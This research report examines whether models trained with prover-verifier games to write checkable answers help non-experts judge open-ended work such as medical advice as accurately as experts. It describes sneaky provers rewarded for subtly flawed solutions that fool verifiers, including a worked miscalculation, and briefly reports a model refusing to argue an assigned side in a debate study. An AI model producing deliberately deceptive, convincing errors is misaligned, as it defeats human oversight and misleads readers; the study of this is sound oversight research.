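# Testing whether legibility-trained models help non-experts judge open-ended work as accurately as experts

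## The question and the ideas behind it

Legibility training teaches a language model to write answers that a less capable reader can check. The researchers who introduced it worked with grade-school mathematics, where every question has a known answer. Much of what people ask language models is more open-ended. Suppose a man without medical training asks a model whether his mother can take a common painkiller with the blood thinner she already uses. The model returns a page and a half that explains how each drug works, what raises the risk of bleeding, and which alternatives exist, and gives a recommendation. He has to accept or reject the answer. Clinicians then read the same answer, decide whether it is sound, and score his verdict against theirs. Over many questions and many readers, the scores measure how well people without expertise can oversee the model in medicine. Researchers would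 like to know whether these readers judge more accurately when the answers come from a model that was trained on mathematics to write checkable solutions.

There is some reason to distrust lay readers' first impressions. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know the source of each text rated even low-accuracy AI answers to medical questions about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants gave ratings rather than judging each answer right or wrong, so the result gives no error rate, but it suggests that a medical answer can be wrong without looking wrong to a lay reader.

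### Sandwiching

The test's design comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), an essay Ajeya Cotra wrote while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her example was also medical. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies and could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

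Cotra proposed to "sandwich" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. Researchers then look for a procedure that lets the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. For instance, people who cannot code might oversee a coding model, or people who know very little physics might oversee long answers to physics questions. In Cotra's full version, the weaker group supplies the training signal. Non-expert judges have a smaller role in a test of legibility training. They lack the knowledge to settle the question alone, and they only accept or reject what the model wrote after its training is over.

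The experts take no part until the final scoring. In the comments under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one reader wanted experts "completely and totally absent from the training process", along with any data from them. Cotra endorsed this and added that she should have stressed it more. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) also barred the non-experts from using anything the experts had already written. The rule is strict because the experiment stands in for a future in which models surpass every available expert. If expert knowledge leaks into the training or the judges' instructions, a good result is weak evidence about that future. Another commenter worried that the medical problem would be too easy, since a developer could fine-tune the model on a corpus of expert medical advice. That might well produce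 good advice, but it would break the rule. For the same reason, a test of legibility training needs a held-out domain, a subject with no questions in the legibility training. The model's general training may still include medical textbooks, since it has to learn medicine somewhere to know more than the judges.

The task must also be one that experts can still judge correctly, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a judge who rejected an answer had caught an error or dismissed a sound answer. Cotra considered models that outperform all humans at something, such as picking stocks. She suggested comparing ordinary people with top analysts when both have the best available assistance, or waiting a year to see which stocks rose. She preferred to do most of the development while experts remain ahead. She argued that if similar tools work in several domains and for people at several levels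 of ability, there is no particular reason for them to fail just when the model overtakes the best human. Testing one domain with one pool of judges gives this plausibility argument very little support.

A less hopeful commenter compared the sandwich to a business owner who knows roughly what they want in a contract but doesn't know the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter wrote that people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Legibility training tries to solve it by, in effect, teaching the lawyer to draft so that the owner can spot a bad clause. This doesn't help an owner who wouldn't recognise a bad clause even in plain words.

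### Legibility as a relation between an output and a judge

In this report, legibility means how accurately a given judge can tell from an output whether it is correct. It is defined only for a particular judge with a particular amount of time. A pupil may not be able to follow a proof that a mathematician can check in a minute, and the same person can reach quite different verdicts with five minutes than with an hour.

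The definition comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and has two conditions. Completeness requires that the model produce correct solutions and that the checker accept them. Soundness requires that the checker reject every incorrect solution, including those from a model of the same kind that is trying to deceive it. No human or neural network meets either condition perfectly, so in practice Kirchner and colleagues looked for a checker that accepts most correct solutions and few incorrect ones.

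Their completeness condition also requires the model to be right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, objected to this because a model can be wrong on some problems and still give correct, checkable proofs on others. They required only that the checker accept a solution whenever it is correct. Their version suits the present question better because it separates the quality of the model's answers from the quality of the judges' verdicts. It also allows a wrong answer to count as legible if the judge can see that it is wrong.

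Pleasant style is another distinct property. Short paragraphs and a courteous tone make the page about the painkiller easier to read, but may not help the reader find a mistake in the dose. Persuasiveness is more dangerous because it raises acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought the programme was most likely to fail this way, with researchers getting outputs that look good to the human supervisors but aren't. Such outputs would score well on any test that measures only how often judges accept an answer or how satisfied they feel.

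Other researchers use "legibility" to mean the readability of a model's private reasoning, the long working text that many current models generate before they answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade that text from 0 to 4 by whether a human could follow it. They state that the grade does not measure correctness, so confused reasoning can earn full marks if a reader can follow it. Five models scored between 97 and almost 100 percent, but the team graded only cases where the model had answered correctly, so the scores cannot show how often a reader would accept a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues make a similar distinction between legibility and explainability, which concerns how the model arrived at its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

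In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out that the literature defines legibility inconsistently, and they add their own measure. They show part of a strong model's reasoning to a weaker model and record whether the weaker model can finish the task. Across 12 models, accuracy and legibility on this measure had a weak negative correlation of −0.39, and the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in legibility. This is a reason not to expect legibility to come automatically with capability, though the measure tests whether a weaker model can continue an argument, which is different from judging it.

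### Known answers, open-ended work and transfer

Legibility training requires knowing which answers are correct. In the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues, a small model learns to predict whether a larger model's solutions are correct. The larger model is rewarded in one role for correct solutions that convince the small model, and in a second role for incorrect solutions that convince it. Both rewards depend on a correctness label, which in mathematics a program supplies by comparing the final answer with a stored one. Without labels, the larger model could be rewarded only for the small model's approval, which would train it to be persuasive whether or not its solutions were correct.

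Here, a task is open-ended when there is no single answer that a program can check. Cotra called such tasks "fuzzy" and contrasted them with Go. AlphaGoZero plays moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but the rules determine who won, and that signal is enough to train on. Advice, summaries and research reports have no comparable signal. Tasks can be more or less open-ended, and an open-ended task can still have right and wrong answers. Clinicians can agree that the page about the painkiller omits a dangerous interaction even though there is no reference text to compare it with. One commenter observed that medicine is a relatively easy case because people mostly share the standards for judging medical advice. Disputed moral questions would be much harder to score.

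A developer who wants legible answers to open-ended questions has to train on questions with known answers and hope that the effect carries over. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset and did not study other domains, but they expected that training on a diverse set of domains might generalise to domains without labels.

Some habits that make a mathematical solution checkable, such as taking one step at a time and stating each assumption, would help a reader in almost any subject. But a solution in school mathematics contains most of its own evidence, so a reader who doubts a line can redo the arithmetic. A claim that two drugs interact depends on facts outside the text, so a lay reader can't verify it from the text alone, however clearly it is written. Consistent with this concern, Roytburg and colleagues found that their measure helped predict whether weak models could verify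 reasoning in mathematics and logic, but that the effect was more moderate for reasoning that depends on facts. The judges in that study were language models, so the result is only a hint about people. Another limit, noted by Kirchner and colleagues, is that some knowledge can hardly be put into words at all, such as what makes a particular face recognisable.

### Scoring the verdicts

Three quantities describe a set of verdicts. Let *a* be the share of correct outputs that the judges accept. Let *f* be the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect outputs that they accept. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct outputs accepted and the share of incorrect outputs rejected:

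balanced accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *f*) / 2

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also depends on *p*, the share of outputs that are correct.

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

This matters because the models being compared will rarely be right equally often. The table shows three imaginary judges, each judging one model that is right 80 percent of the time and another that is right 60 percent.

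| Judge | *a* | *f* | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy at *p* = 80% | Accuracy at *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Trusting, checks a little | 90% | 40% | 75% | 84% | 78% |
| Suspicious | 60% | 10% | 75% | 66% | 72% |

On the better model, a judge who accepts everything without reading scores 14 points higher in plain accuracy than the suspicious judge. The judge who accepts everything scores 6 points lower on the weaker model without judging any worse. If legibility training makes a model's answers correct less often, plain accuracy could therefore fail to rise when the judges have improved, or fall even though they judge no worse.

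Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report the same reversal with real data. Two automated judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3 percent of which were violations. The first judge caught 76 percent of the violations and cleared 85 percent of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. The second judge therefore had higher plain accuracy (90 percent to 85), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81 percent to 75).

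Collot and colleagues also show that if judges with fixed *a* and *f* assess two models, the gap they measure equals the true gap multiplied by *a* − *f*. Judges with *a* at 90 percent and *f* at 40 percent would see half of any real difference. In a test of legibility training, however, *a* and *f* should differ between the models, so researchers have to measure both separately for each model. A higher acceptance rate alone might mean better answers or merely more convincing ones.

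Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make. The trusting judge and the suspicious judge both score 75 percent, but the trusting one accepts four times as many wrong answers. For medical advice, that difference may matter more than anything else in the table, so the false acceptance rate belongs beside balanced accuracy in any report of results. It is also harder to estimate than balanced accuracy when a model is usually right. If 5 percent of 200 outputs are wrong, a judge's false acceptance rate rests on only ten outputs, and changing the verdict on one of them moves the rate by ten points.

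### The hypothesis

The test fixes a held-out domain, a set of questions, a pool of non-expert judges and a time limit. Let *B*<sub>L</sub> be the judges' balanced accuracy on the legibility-trained model's outputs. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be their balanced accuracy under a baseline. The most direct baseline uses outputs from a correctness-trained model, which was rewarded only for reaching the right final answer. Let *B*<sub>E</sub> be the balanced accuracy of experts who read the same legibility-trained outputs as the judges. These experts cannot be the people whose verdicts serve as the reference, because they would then score 100 percent by construction.

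The weak form of the hypothesis is that non-experts judge the legibility-trained model's work more accurately than they judge under the baseline (*B*<sub>L</sub> > *B*<sub>0</sub>). The strong form is that *B*<sub>L</sub> comes close to *B*<sub>E</sub>, within a margin that the researchers fix before they collect any verdicts. If non-experts score 60 percent under the baseline and 72 percent with the legibility-trained model, while experts score 90 percent, the weak form holds, but the non-experts have closed only 12 points of the 30-point gap. Non-experts might also match the experts because the baseline is already as high as *B*<sub>E</sub>. The strong form would then hold, but not because of the training, and the questions would have been too easy for a sandwiching experiment.

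Both forms are claims about transfer, so testing them also requires measuring judges' accuracy in the training domain. If judges become more accurate on mathematics, where the model was trained, but not on medicine, the skill did not transfer. If they improve on neither, the training did not work, and the medical result is not evidence about transfer.

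## How models are trained for legibility and what human tests on mathematics showed

Testing whether legibility training transfers to open-ended work only makes sense if the training works on mathematics. The evidence that it does comes largely from one experiment at OpenAI, in which Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and asked contractors to check the solutions within a time limit. Their method adapts a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which a strong model (the prover) tries to convince a weak model (the verifier).

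### The training, round by round

Kirchner and colleagues took their problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems, and added 100,000 more that ChatGPT had generated. They randomly assigned half the problems to training the prover and half to training the verifier. Both models had already been lightly trained on mathematical text, including proofs by people. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover had about a thousand times the verifier's pretraining compute (the calculation that goes into building a model).

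Each round begins with the verifier. The researchers sample solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, or from the starting model in the opening round, and keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The verifier gives a solution *z* to a problem *x* a score *V*(*x*, *z*), and it learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. For a correct solution *z*<sub>1</sub> and an incorrect solution *z*<sub>2</sub>, training pushes this quantity up:

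log σ(*V*(*x*, *z*<sub>1</sub>) − *V*(*x*, *z*<sub>2</sub>))

The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, σ gives 0.88, and if the two scores are equal, it gives 0.5. Only the gap matters, so the verifier could add the same constant to all its scores for a problem without changing the result. The researchers therefore add a penalty proportional to *V*², which keeps the scores near zero.

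Next, the prover trains against the finished verifier. One model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and the researchers assign its role at random through its instructions. In both roles, they tell it to explain every step in detail. In the sneaky role, they also tell it to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point the flaw out. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. The researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score to get *V*′, and reward the prover as follows.

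| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, scores above the batch average | +*V*′ | −*V*′ |
| Incorrect, scores above the batch average | −*V*′ | +*V*′ |
| Any solution that scores at or below the average | −1 | −1 |

This reward favors convincingness over correctness. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores below average loses a full point, while an incorrect one that scores 0.2 above average loses only 0.2. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which the prover receives the verifier's score if the solution's correctness fits the role and a fixed −2 if it doesn't. This rule worked worse. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had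 written a solution. Under the reward in the table, its guesses were almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. Under the stricter rule, the roles stayed easy to tell apart. This failure matters for transfer because a prover that has learned only a style could use that style in medicine without making medical errors any easier to find.

After each round, the researchers add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and return both models to their starting weights before the next round. Tricks that fooled one verifier become training examples for the next. To measure the effect, the researchers trained separate provers solely to attack each verifier. Over five rounds, these attackers generally needed more and more training steps to succeed. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every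 attack within 8,000 steps, but one with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

The sneaky solutions also changed. An early one, for a problem about a charity lemonade stall, digressed into the meaning of the word "lemonade" and guesses about the seller's relatives. A later one was for a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using $50 gallons of paint that each cover 400 square feet. It set out every step in order but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, an error a reader can catch only by redoing the division. As a result, it had the flatmates buying four gallons instead of three and paying $100 each instead of $75.

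### What the equilibrium theorem covers

Completeness and soundness, the two conditions for a checkable model, can be stated formally. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* gives the right answer to problem *x*, and 0 otherwise. In this idealised version, the verifier's verdict *v*(*x*, *z*) lies between 0 and 1. Let π be the prover and *H* the family of models it belongs to.

- Completeness: for every problem *x*, *c*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
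- Soundness: for every prover π′ in *H* and every problem *x*, if *c*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues analyze a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then makes its best response. The verifier judges an even mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions and is penalized whenever its verdict differs from the truth. The prover's reward must be higher for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must rise with the verifier's verdict. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness exactly when they belong to an equilibrium of this game.

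In outline, the proof of soundness is by contradiction. A verifier that judges everything correctly has zero loss, so the verifier's loss at an equilibrium must be zero. If some wrong solution would still get a verdict above zero, the sneaky prover could increase its reward by switching to that solution, so the game would not be at an equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that *H* contains every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, but language models are probabilistic and can represent only some of those mappings. Training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium either. Alternating between the two models can at best approximate a local equilibrium, in which neither model gains from a small change. The reward in the table also violates the theorem's first requirement, because a convincing incorrect solution can receive a higher reward than an unconvincing correct one.

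For a test of transfer, the theorem's scope is a more serious limit than its assumptions. It covers only problems that can occur in the training distribution, and its judge is the verifier model. A perfect equilibrium on school mathematics would therefore imply nothing about medical questions or human readers. Even within mathematics, experiments are needed to find out whether people benefit.

### The test with 75 contractors

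For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues used problems from the GSM8K test set. They sampled solutions from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the starting model, and from a correctness-trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. They took at most one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each model, and dropped problems that had yielded only correct or only incorrect solutions.

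Each of the 75 contractors judged a random, balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from every model. They had 45 seconds per solution, a limit that stood in for a lack of knowledge, and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. If time ran out, they had to guess. Nobody worked for more than four hours, pay depended only on completing the task, and the researchers didn't tell the contractors whether their verdicts were right. The researchers excluded four people whose verdicts were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and reported 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person.

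The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate on the correctness-trained model's solutions. The paper shows the accuracies only in plots, but OpenAI reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions. If they had misjudged 15 percent of the starting model's solutions, they would have misjudged nearly 30 percent of the correctness-trained model's, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

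With the legibility-trained model, the contractors' accuracy rose and their checking time fell over successive rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. The training therefore kept solutions as easy to judge as they had been at the start, but no easier, while the model learned to solve many more problems. Correctness training, by contrast, made solutions harder to judge.

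It is uncertain how much of that damage a typical correctness-trained model would show. The solutions in this experiment grew longer during training because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped at an earlier, less accurate but more legible checkpoint, though they knew of no principled way to choose one. A correctness-trained model that still wrote ordinary prose would have been a stronger baseline.

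The contractors saw roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so their mean accuracy is close to balanced accuracy. But the paper does not report separately how often they accepted correct and incorrect solutions, so it gives no false acceptance rate. Legibility training may have made the contractors better at rejecting wrong solutions or more willing to accept right ones.

The marking also did not quite match the task. The contractors were told to judge whether the whole solution was valid, while the paper defines a correct solution by its final answer. A contractor who rejected a solution because of a real mistake would have been marked wrong if the final answer happened to be right. This probably happens rarely in school arithmetic, but it would matter more in subjects where a sound recommendation can rest on a bad argument.

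### The pilot

Some of the paper's plots come from an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution. They went through the rounds in order, starting with round 0, over about a month, so a trend across rounds could reflect practice or fatigue. The main test used random assignment, which dealt with this problem.

The pilot is the source of three plots:

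- the contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions;
- their accuracy when the verifier is as large as the prover;
- their accuracy when the prover has no role and simply earns the verifier's score, whether or not its answer is right.

The result on sneaky solutions matters most, because the paper's abstract reports without qualification that human accuracy on them fell during training. If the contractors improved with practice, the true decline was larger than the plot shows, but if they grew tired, there may have been no decline. The researchers also used GPT-4 to rate short portions of the sneaky solutions, and its ratings give some indirect support for a decline. The average rating rose over the rounds while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low, which suggests that the errors were confined to fewer places but doesn't establish that people missed more of them.

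When the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. This is at most weak evidence that people benefit only if the prover is also rewarded for correctness, because there were only ten contractors and the order of the rounds was a confound.

### The accuracy cost and the size of the verifier

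The legibility-trained model solved fewer problems than the correctness-trained one, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee read the original results as showing about 60 percent accuracy for the legibility-trained model and 80 percent for the correctness-trained one. OpenAI reports that the legibility-trained model kept half of the improvement from correctness training. If both accounts are right, the starting model solved about 40 percent of the problems.

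This loss of accuracy may come partly from the experiment's design. The same text served as the prover's working and as the explanation for the reader, so making it easier to check may have limited how the prover could reason. The helpful and sneaky provers also shared one set of weights, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the loss.

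The size of the verifier affects both accuracy and legibility. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. One sample solution to a question about the age of a girl's father contained repeated promises to introduce "useful notations", followed by a calculation in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds.

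Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, and that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They add that badly tuned settings could explain either failure. If they are right about the verifiers, the best ratio probably depends on the subject, because a verifier that can follow school arithmetic may know too little to check an argument about drug interactions. Developers who train on a wider range of subjects therefore can't assume that a ratio of a thousandth will still work.

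### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues proposed avoiding the accuracy cost by having one model solve the problem without having to be legible and another turn the result into a legible justification. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's final answer and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI's, with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier.

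On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of cases, so their accuracy could hardly differ. Kim and Lee also trained a model with their own version of the older method, and it reached only 22.3 percent accuracy.

That figure probably overstates how much accuracy the older method loses. It is about two-fifths of the solver's accuracy, whereas OpenAI's legibility-trained model kept about three-quarters of the accuracy of its correctness-trained counterpart. Kim and Lee changed the training algorithm, the verifier's loss and the prompts, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training. They stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They also note that the older method gave the prover no space to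 reason before it wrote its proof, which could account for much of the lost accuracy.

Kim and Lee ran no human test, so it is not known whether the translations are easier to judge. They observed that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured, but one of their samples shows why this isn't enough to make an answer easy to judge. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation gives yesterday's figure as 42, today's as 126, and the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Every line of working in both is true, and a hurried reader could easily prefer the sneaky translation because its answer follows from the line above.

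The method also has a problem when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43 percent of the test problems, because a faithful translator has to preserve the wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that the faithful translator is then trying to trick the verifier, just as the sneaky one is. Their practical reward does not fully remove this incentive. When the solver is wrong, a translation with an above-average verifier score loses points equal to its rescaled score, while one at or below the average loses 2 points. With four translations per group, the rescaled score cannot exceed about 1.7, so a convincing translation of a wrong answer always loses fewer points than an unconvincing one. This is harmless in theory because the verifier can't be fooled at equilibrium, but human readers can be. A human test of this method would therefore need to count how often people accept the solver's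 mistakes after translation.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a single model and added a second term to its correctness reward. They deleted the final answer from the model's reasoning and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, infer it twice, once with the question in view and once without. If the two inferences agreed, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Training for correctness alone reduced sufficiency on 17 of 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. Rewarding sufficiency as well raised it and left accuracy about the same. This suggests that a model can learn to spell out its reasoning without losing accuracy. Sufficiency is a weaker property than legibility, though, because reasoning that leads plainly to a wrong answer still counts as sufficient. The training had no sneaky role, and no people judged the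 results.

### Whether the effect reaches beyond mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues found that legibility transferred from a small verifier model to human contractors, which surprised them. They hoped it would also transfer to other subjects but did not test this. Like them, Kim and Lee trained and tested only on school mathematics.

No later study appears to have tested whether a legibility-trained model makes judges, human or model, more accurate in a subject outside its training. The review of earlier work in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites only the 2024 experiment as evidence that this kind of training helps human raters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes training models directly for this purpose as an open challenge.

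Zhu and colleagues compared mathematics with factual questions, using models that had no legibility training. They measured whether a model's justification helps a rater decide if its answer is correct. Most of the raters were language models, which the team first compared with 19 undergraduates on competition-style mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 percent of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the justification, so the justifications did not help them even in mathematics. Rewriting justifications in a clearer style did not help the model raters. They improved on mathematics when the rewriting drew on the answering model's other attempts at the same problem, which exposed inconsistencies, and on factual questions when it drew on an external fact-check.

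These results give more reason to doubt that legibility training on mathematics would carry over to medicine, where the facts a reader needs are often not in the text. The training might still carry over if it changes more than style. For example, a model might learn to state the claim its answer depends on, which a reader could then look up in a reference work.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) used an exchange between two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, to pick out answers that seemed safe to trust. The 513 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. In mathematics, 76.7 percent of the trusted answers were correct, against 27.6 percent of the rest. In biology and medicine, the figures were 50.0 and 32.9 percent. If trusting an answer counts as accepting it, these percentages imply a balanced accuracy of about 73 percent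 in mathematics and 59 percent in biology and medicine. The false acceptance rate was near 40 percent in both, but the exchange accepted about 85 percent of correct answers in mathematics and only 57 percent in biology and medicine. The samples are small (89 and 147 questions), neither model had legibility training, and a frontier model is a poor substitute for a lay reader. Still, the pattern is a reason for a medical test to count the sound answers that judges reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

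## Choosing tasks outside the training domain and the people who judge

School mathematics suited the first human test because a program could label the solutions and a 45-second limit was enough to cause readers to make mistakes. In a held-out domain, experts have to supply the labels, and readers should make mistakes because they don't know the subject, even with unlimited time. Few tasks meet these requirements, and a small pilot can rule out most of the unsuitable ones before researchers pay for the main study.

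### Four conditions and how to check them

For a test of legibility training, the sandwiching set-up that Bowman and colleagues used comes down to four conditions.

| Condition | What the pilot does | Reason to drop the task |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts do poorly alone | Judges see the question and the bare answer, with no explanation | Their balanced accuracy is already far above 50% |
| Experts can settle the question | Two experts judge the same outputs separately | They often disagree |
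| The model makes real mistakes | Experts count and describe the errors of every model in the study | One model makes too few, or anyone could spot them |
| The answer can be argued in words | Other non-experts judge with an expert's written explanation beside the output | Their balanced accuracy barely rises |

When judges already do well from the answer alone, an explanation can add little. The undergraduates whom Zhu and colleagues tested did so well this way that even a perfect justification could have added only about 16 points. A small pilot can detect this problem, since one verdict on each of 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs gives balanced accuracy to within about ten points.

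The check with expert explanations gives a rough upper limit on how much a model's writing can help non-experts. If they still can't tell a sound answer from an unsound one after reading the best explanation an expert can write, better writing by a model is unlikely to help. Some questions fail this check. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of flawed research designs, points out that nobody can settle certain design choices on paper, and that researchers may have to run both versions of an experiment to learn which was sounder. The people and questions from this check can't appear in the main study, because the explanations contain expert knowledge.

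### What stopped the NYU pilots

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes pilots of a related experiment, which researchers at New York University then dropped in that form. Five judges with no programming experience saw a short piece of Python code and an input, and had to pick which of two outputs the code would produce. In debates, one language model argued for each output. In consultancies, a single model argued for an output that the researchers picked at random, so it defended the wrong one about half the time. The judges could question the models and search the web.

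The researchers wanted the judges to be wrong often in the consultancies, since that would show that a model could exploit their ignorance. In the first pilot, with easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo, the judges were right in 10 of 10 consultancies and 8 of 10 debates. In the second, with harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, they were right in 9 of 10 consultancies and 8 of 10 debates. These samples are too small to rank the two formats, since nine right out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100. But neither pilot gave any sign that the models could reliably fool the judges.

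The transcripts suggest why. GPT-4 Turbo defended one wrong output by appealing to the code's abstract and metaphorical logic, which made the judge suspicious. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Refusals were less common on harder questions, but there the models defending correct outputs also made many mistakes. One judge caught a model claiming that 14 is less than 5. Another judge worked through the computation by hand, so at least some questions did not require the knowledge the judges were supposed to lack.

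The researchers did not count this as evidence against debate, because they had never created the situation that debate is meant to handle. A test of legibility training can avoid part of this difficulty by using the model's own errors, so it doesn't need a model that lies on request. Those errors still have to be convincing, because if non-experts already reject nearly every wrong answer from the correctness-trained model, the test cannot show a benefit from legibility training.

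### Why strong models leave fewer suitable tasks

The NYU researchers struggled with models that were too weak to mislead people. By 2026, a more common problem is that models make too few mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) surveyed question sets with checkable answers and found most of them saturated or noisily labelled. A set is saturated when models score about as high as the errors in its labels allow. Their companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), lists four sets they dropped for saturation, including an extended version of the one used in the first NYU pilot, and three they dropped for bad labels, including APPS, the source of the questions in the second pilot.

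*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the observation that AI systems now surpass experts in some areas, and that experts specialise so narrowly that no single one can settle certain tasks. A question about a patient with heart and kidney disease might need two specialists, and neither could vouch for the whole answer. This doesn't show whether a given model surpasses clinicians on a given set of medical questions, so the pilot has to test that.

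Rare errors make the experiment more expensive because experts have to label more outputs to find them. Collecting 100 wrong outputs requires labeling about 250 if the model is wrong 40 percent of the time, and about 2,000 if it is wrong 5 percent of the time. Labeling mistakes also distort the results more when errors are rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and the experts catch all 50 but also mark 5 percent of the correct ones as wrong. Nearly half of the roughly 98 answers they mark as wrong will then be correct. A judge who never made a mistake would accept those correct answers, and so would appear to have a false acceptance rate of almost 50 percent.

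**Harder open-ended work** is the most realistic remedy, because the mistakes are the model's own and people will want this kind of work from it. However, reliable labels are harder to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). Splitting a research task into smaller parts can leave judgements like this one, on which experts disagree. Harder questions therefore help supply the mistakes the test needs, but experts may not be able to settle the right answers.

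**A deliberately weaker model** gives experts back their advantage over the model and makes more errors for judges to find. It may also be the only option outside the large laboratories, since Kim and Lee ran their legibility training on a model with seven billion parameters. But such a model might not know more medicine than an educated layperson, and sandwiching requires a model that knows more than the non-experts and less than the experts. Its errors may also be cruder than those of a stronger model, like the claim that 14 is less than 5. Judges who learn to catch crude errors in legible text may be no better at catching subtle ones.

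**Planted errors** let researchers control the number and location of mistakes. Ebadian and colleagues took descriptions of experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers and had a language model edit each one to introduce one flaw, such as an unfair comparison between two methods. A typical description is about 1,050 words long, and a typical edit changes only 2 percent of the text. People with graduate training reviewed a sample of the 1,858 pairs of original and edited descriptions, and the team estimates from their reviews that 86 percent of all the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. The team also warns that an isolated flaw makes judging easier than in practice, where several weaknesses can interact.

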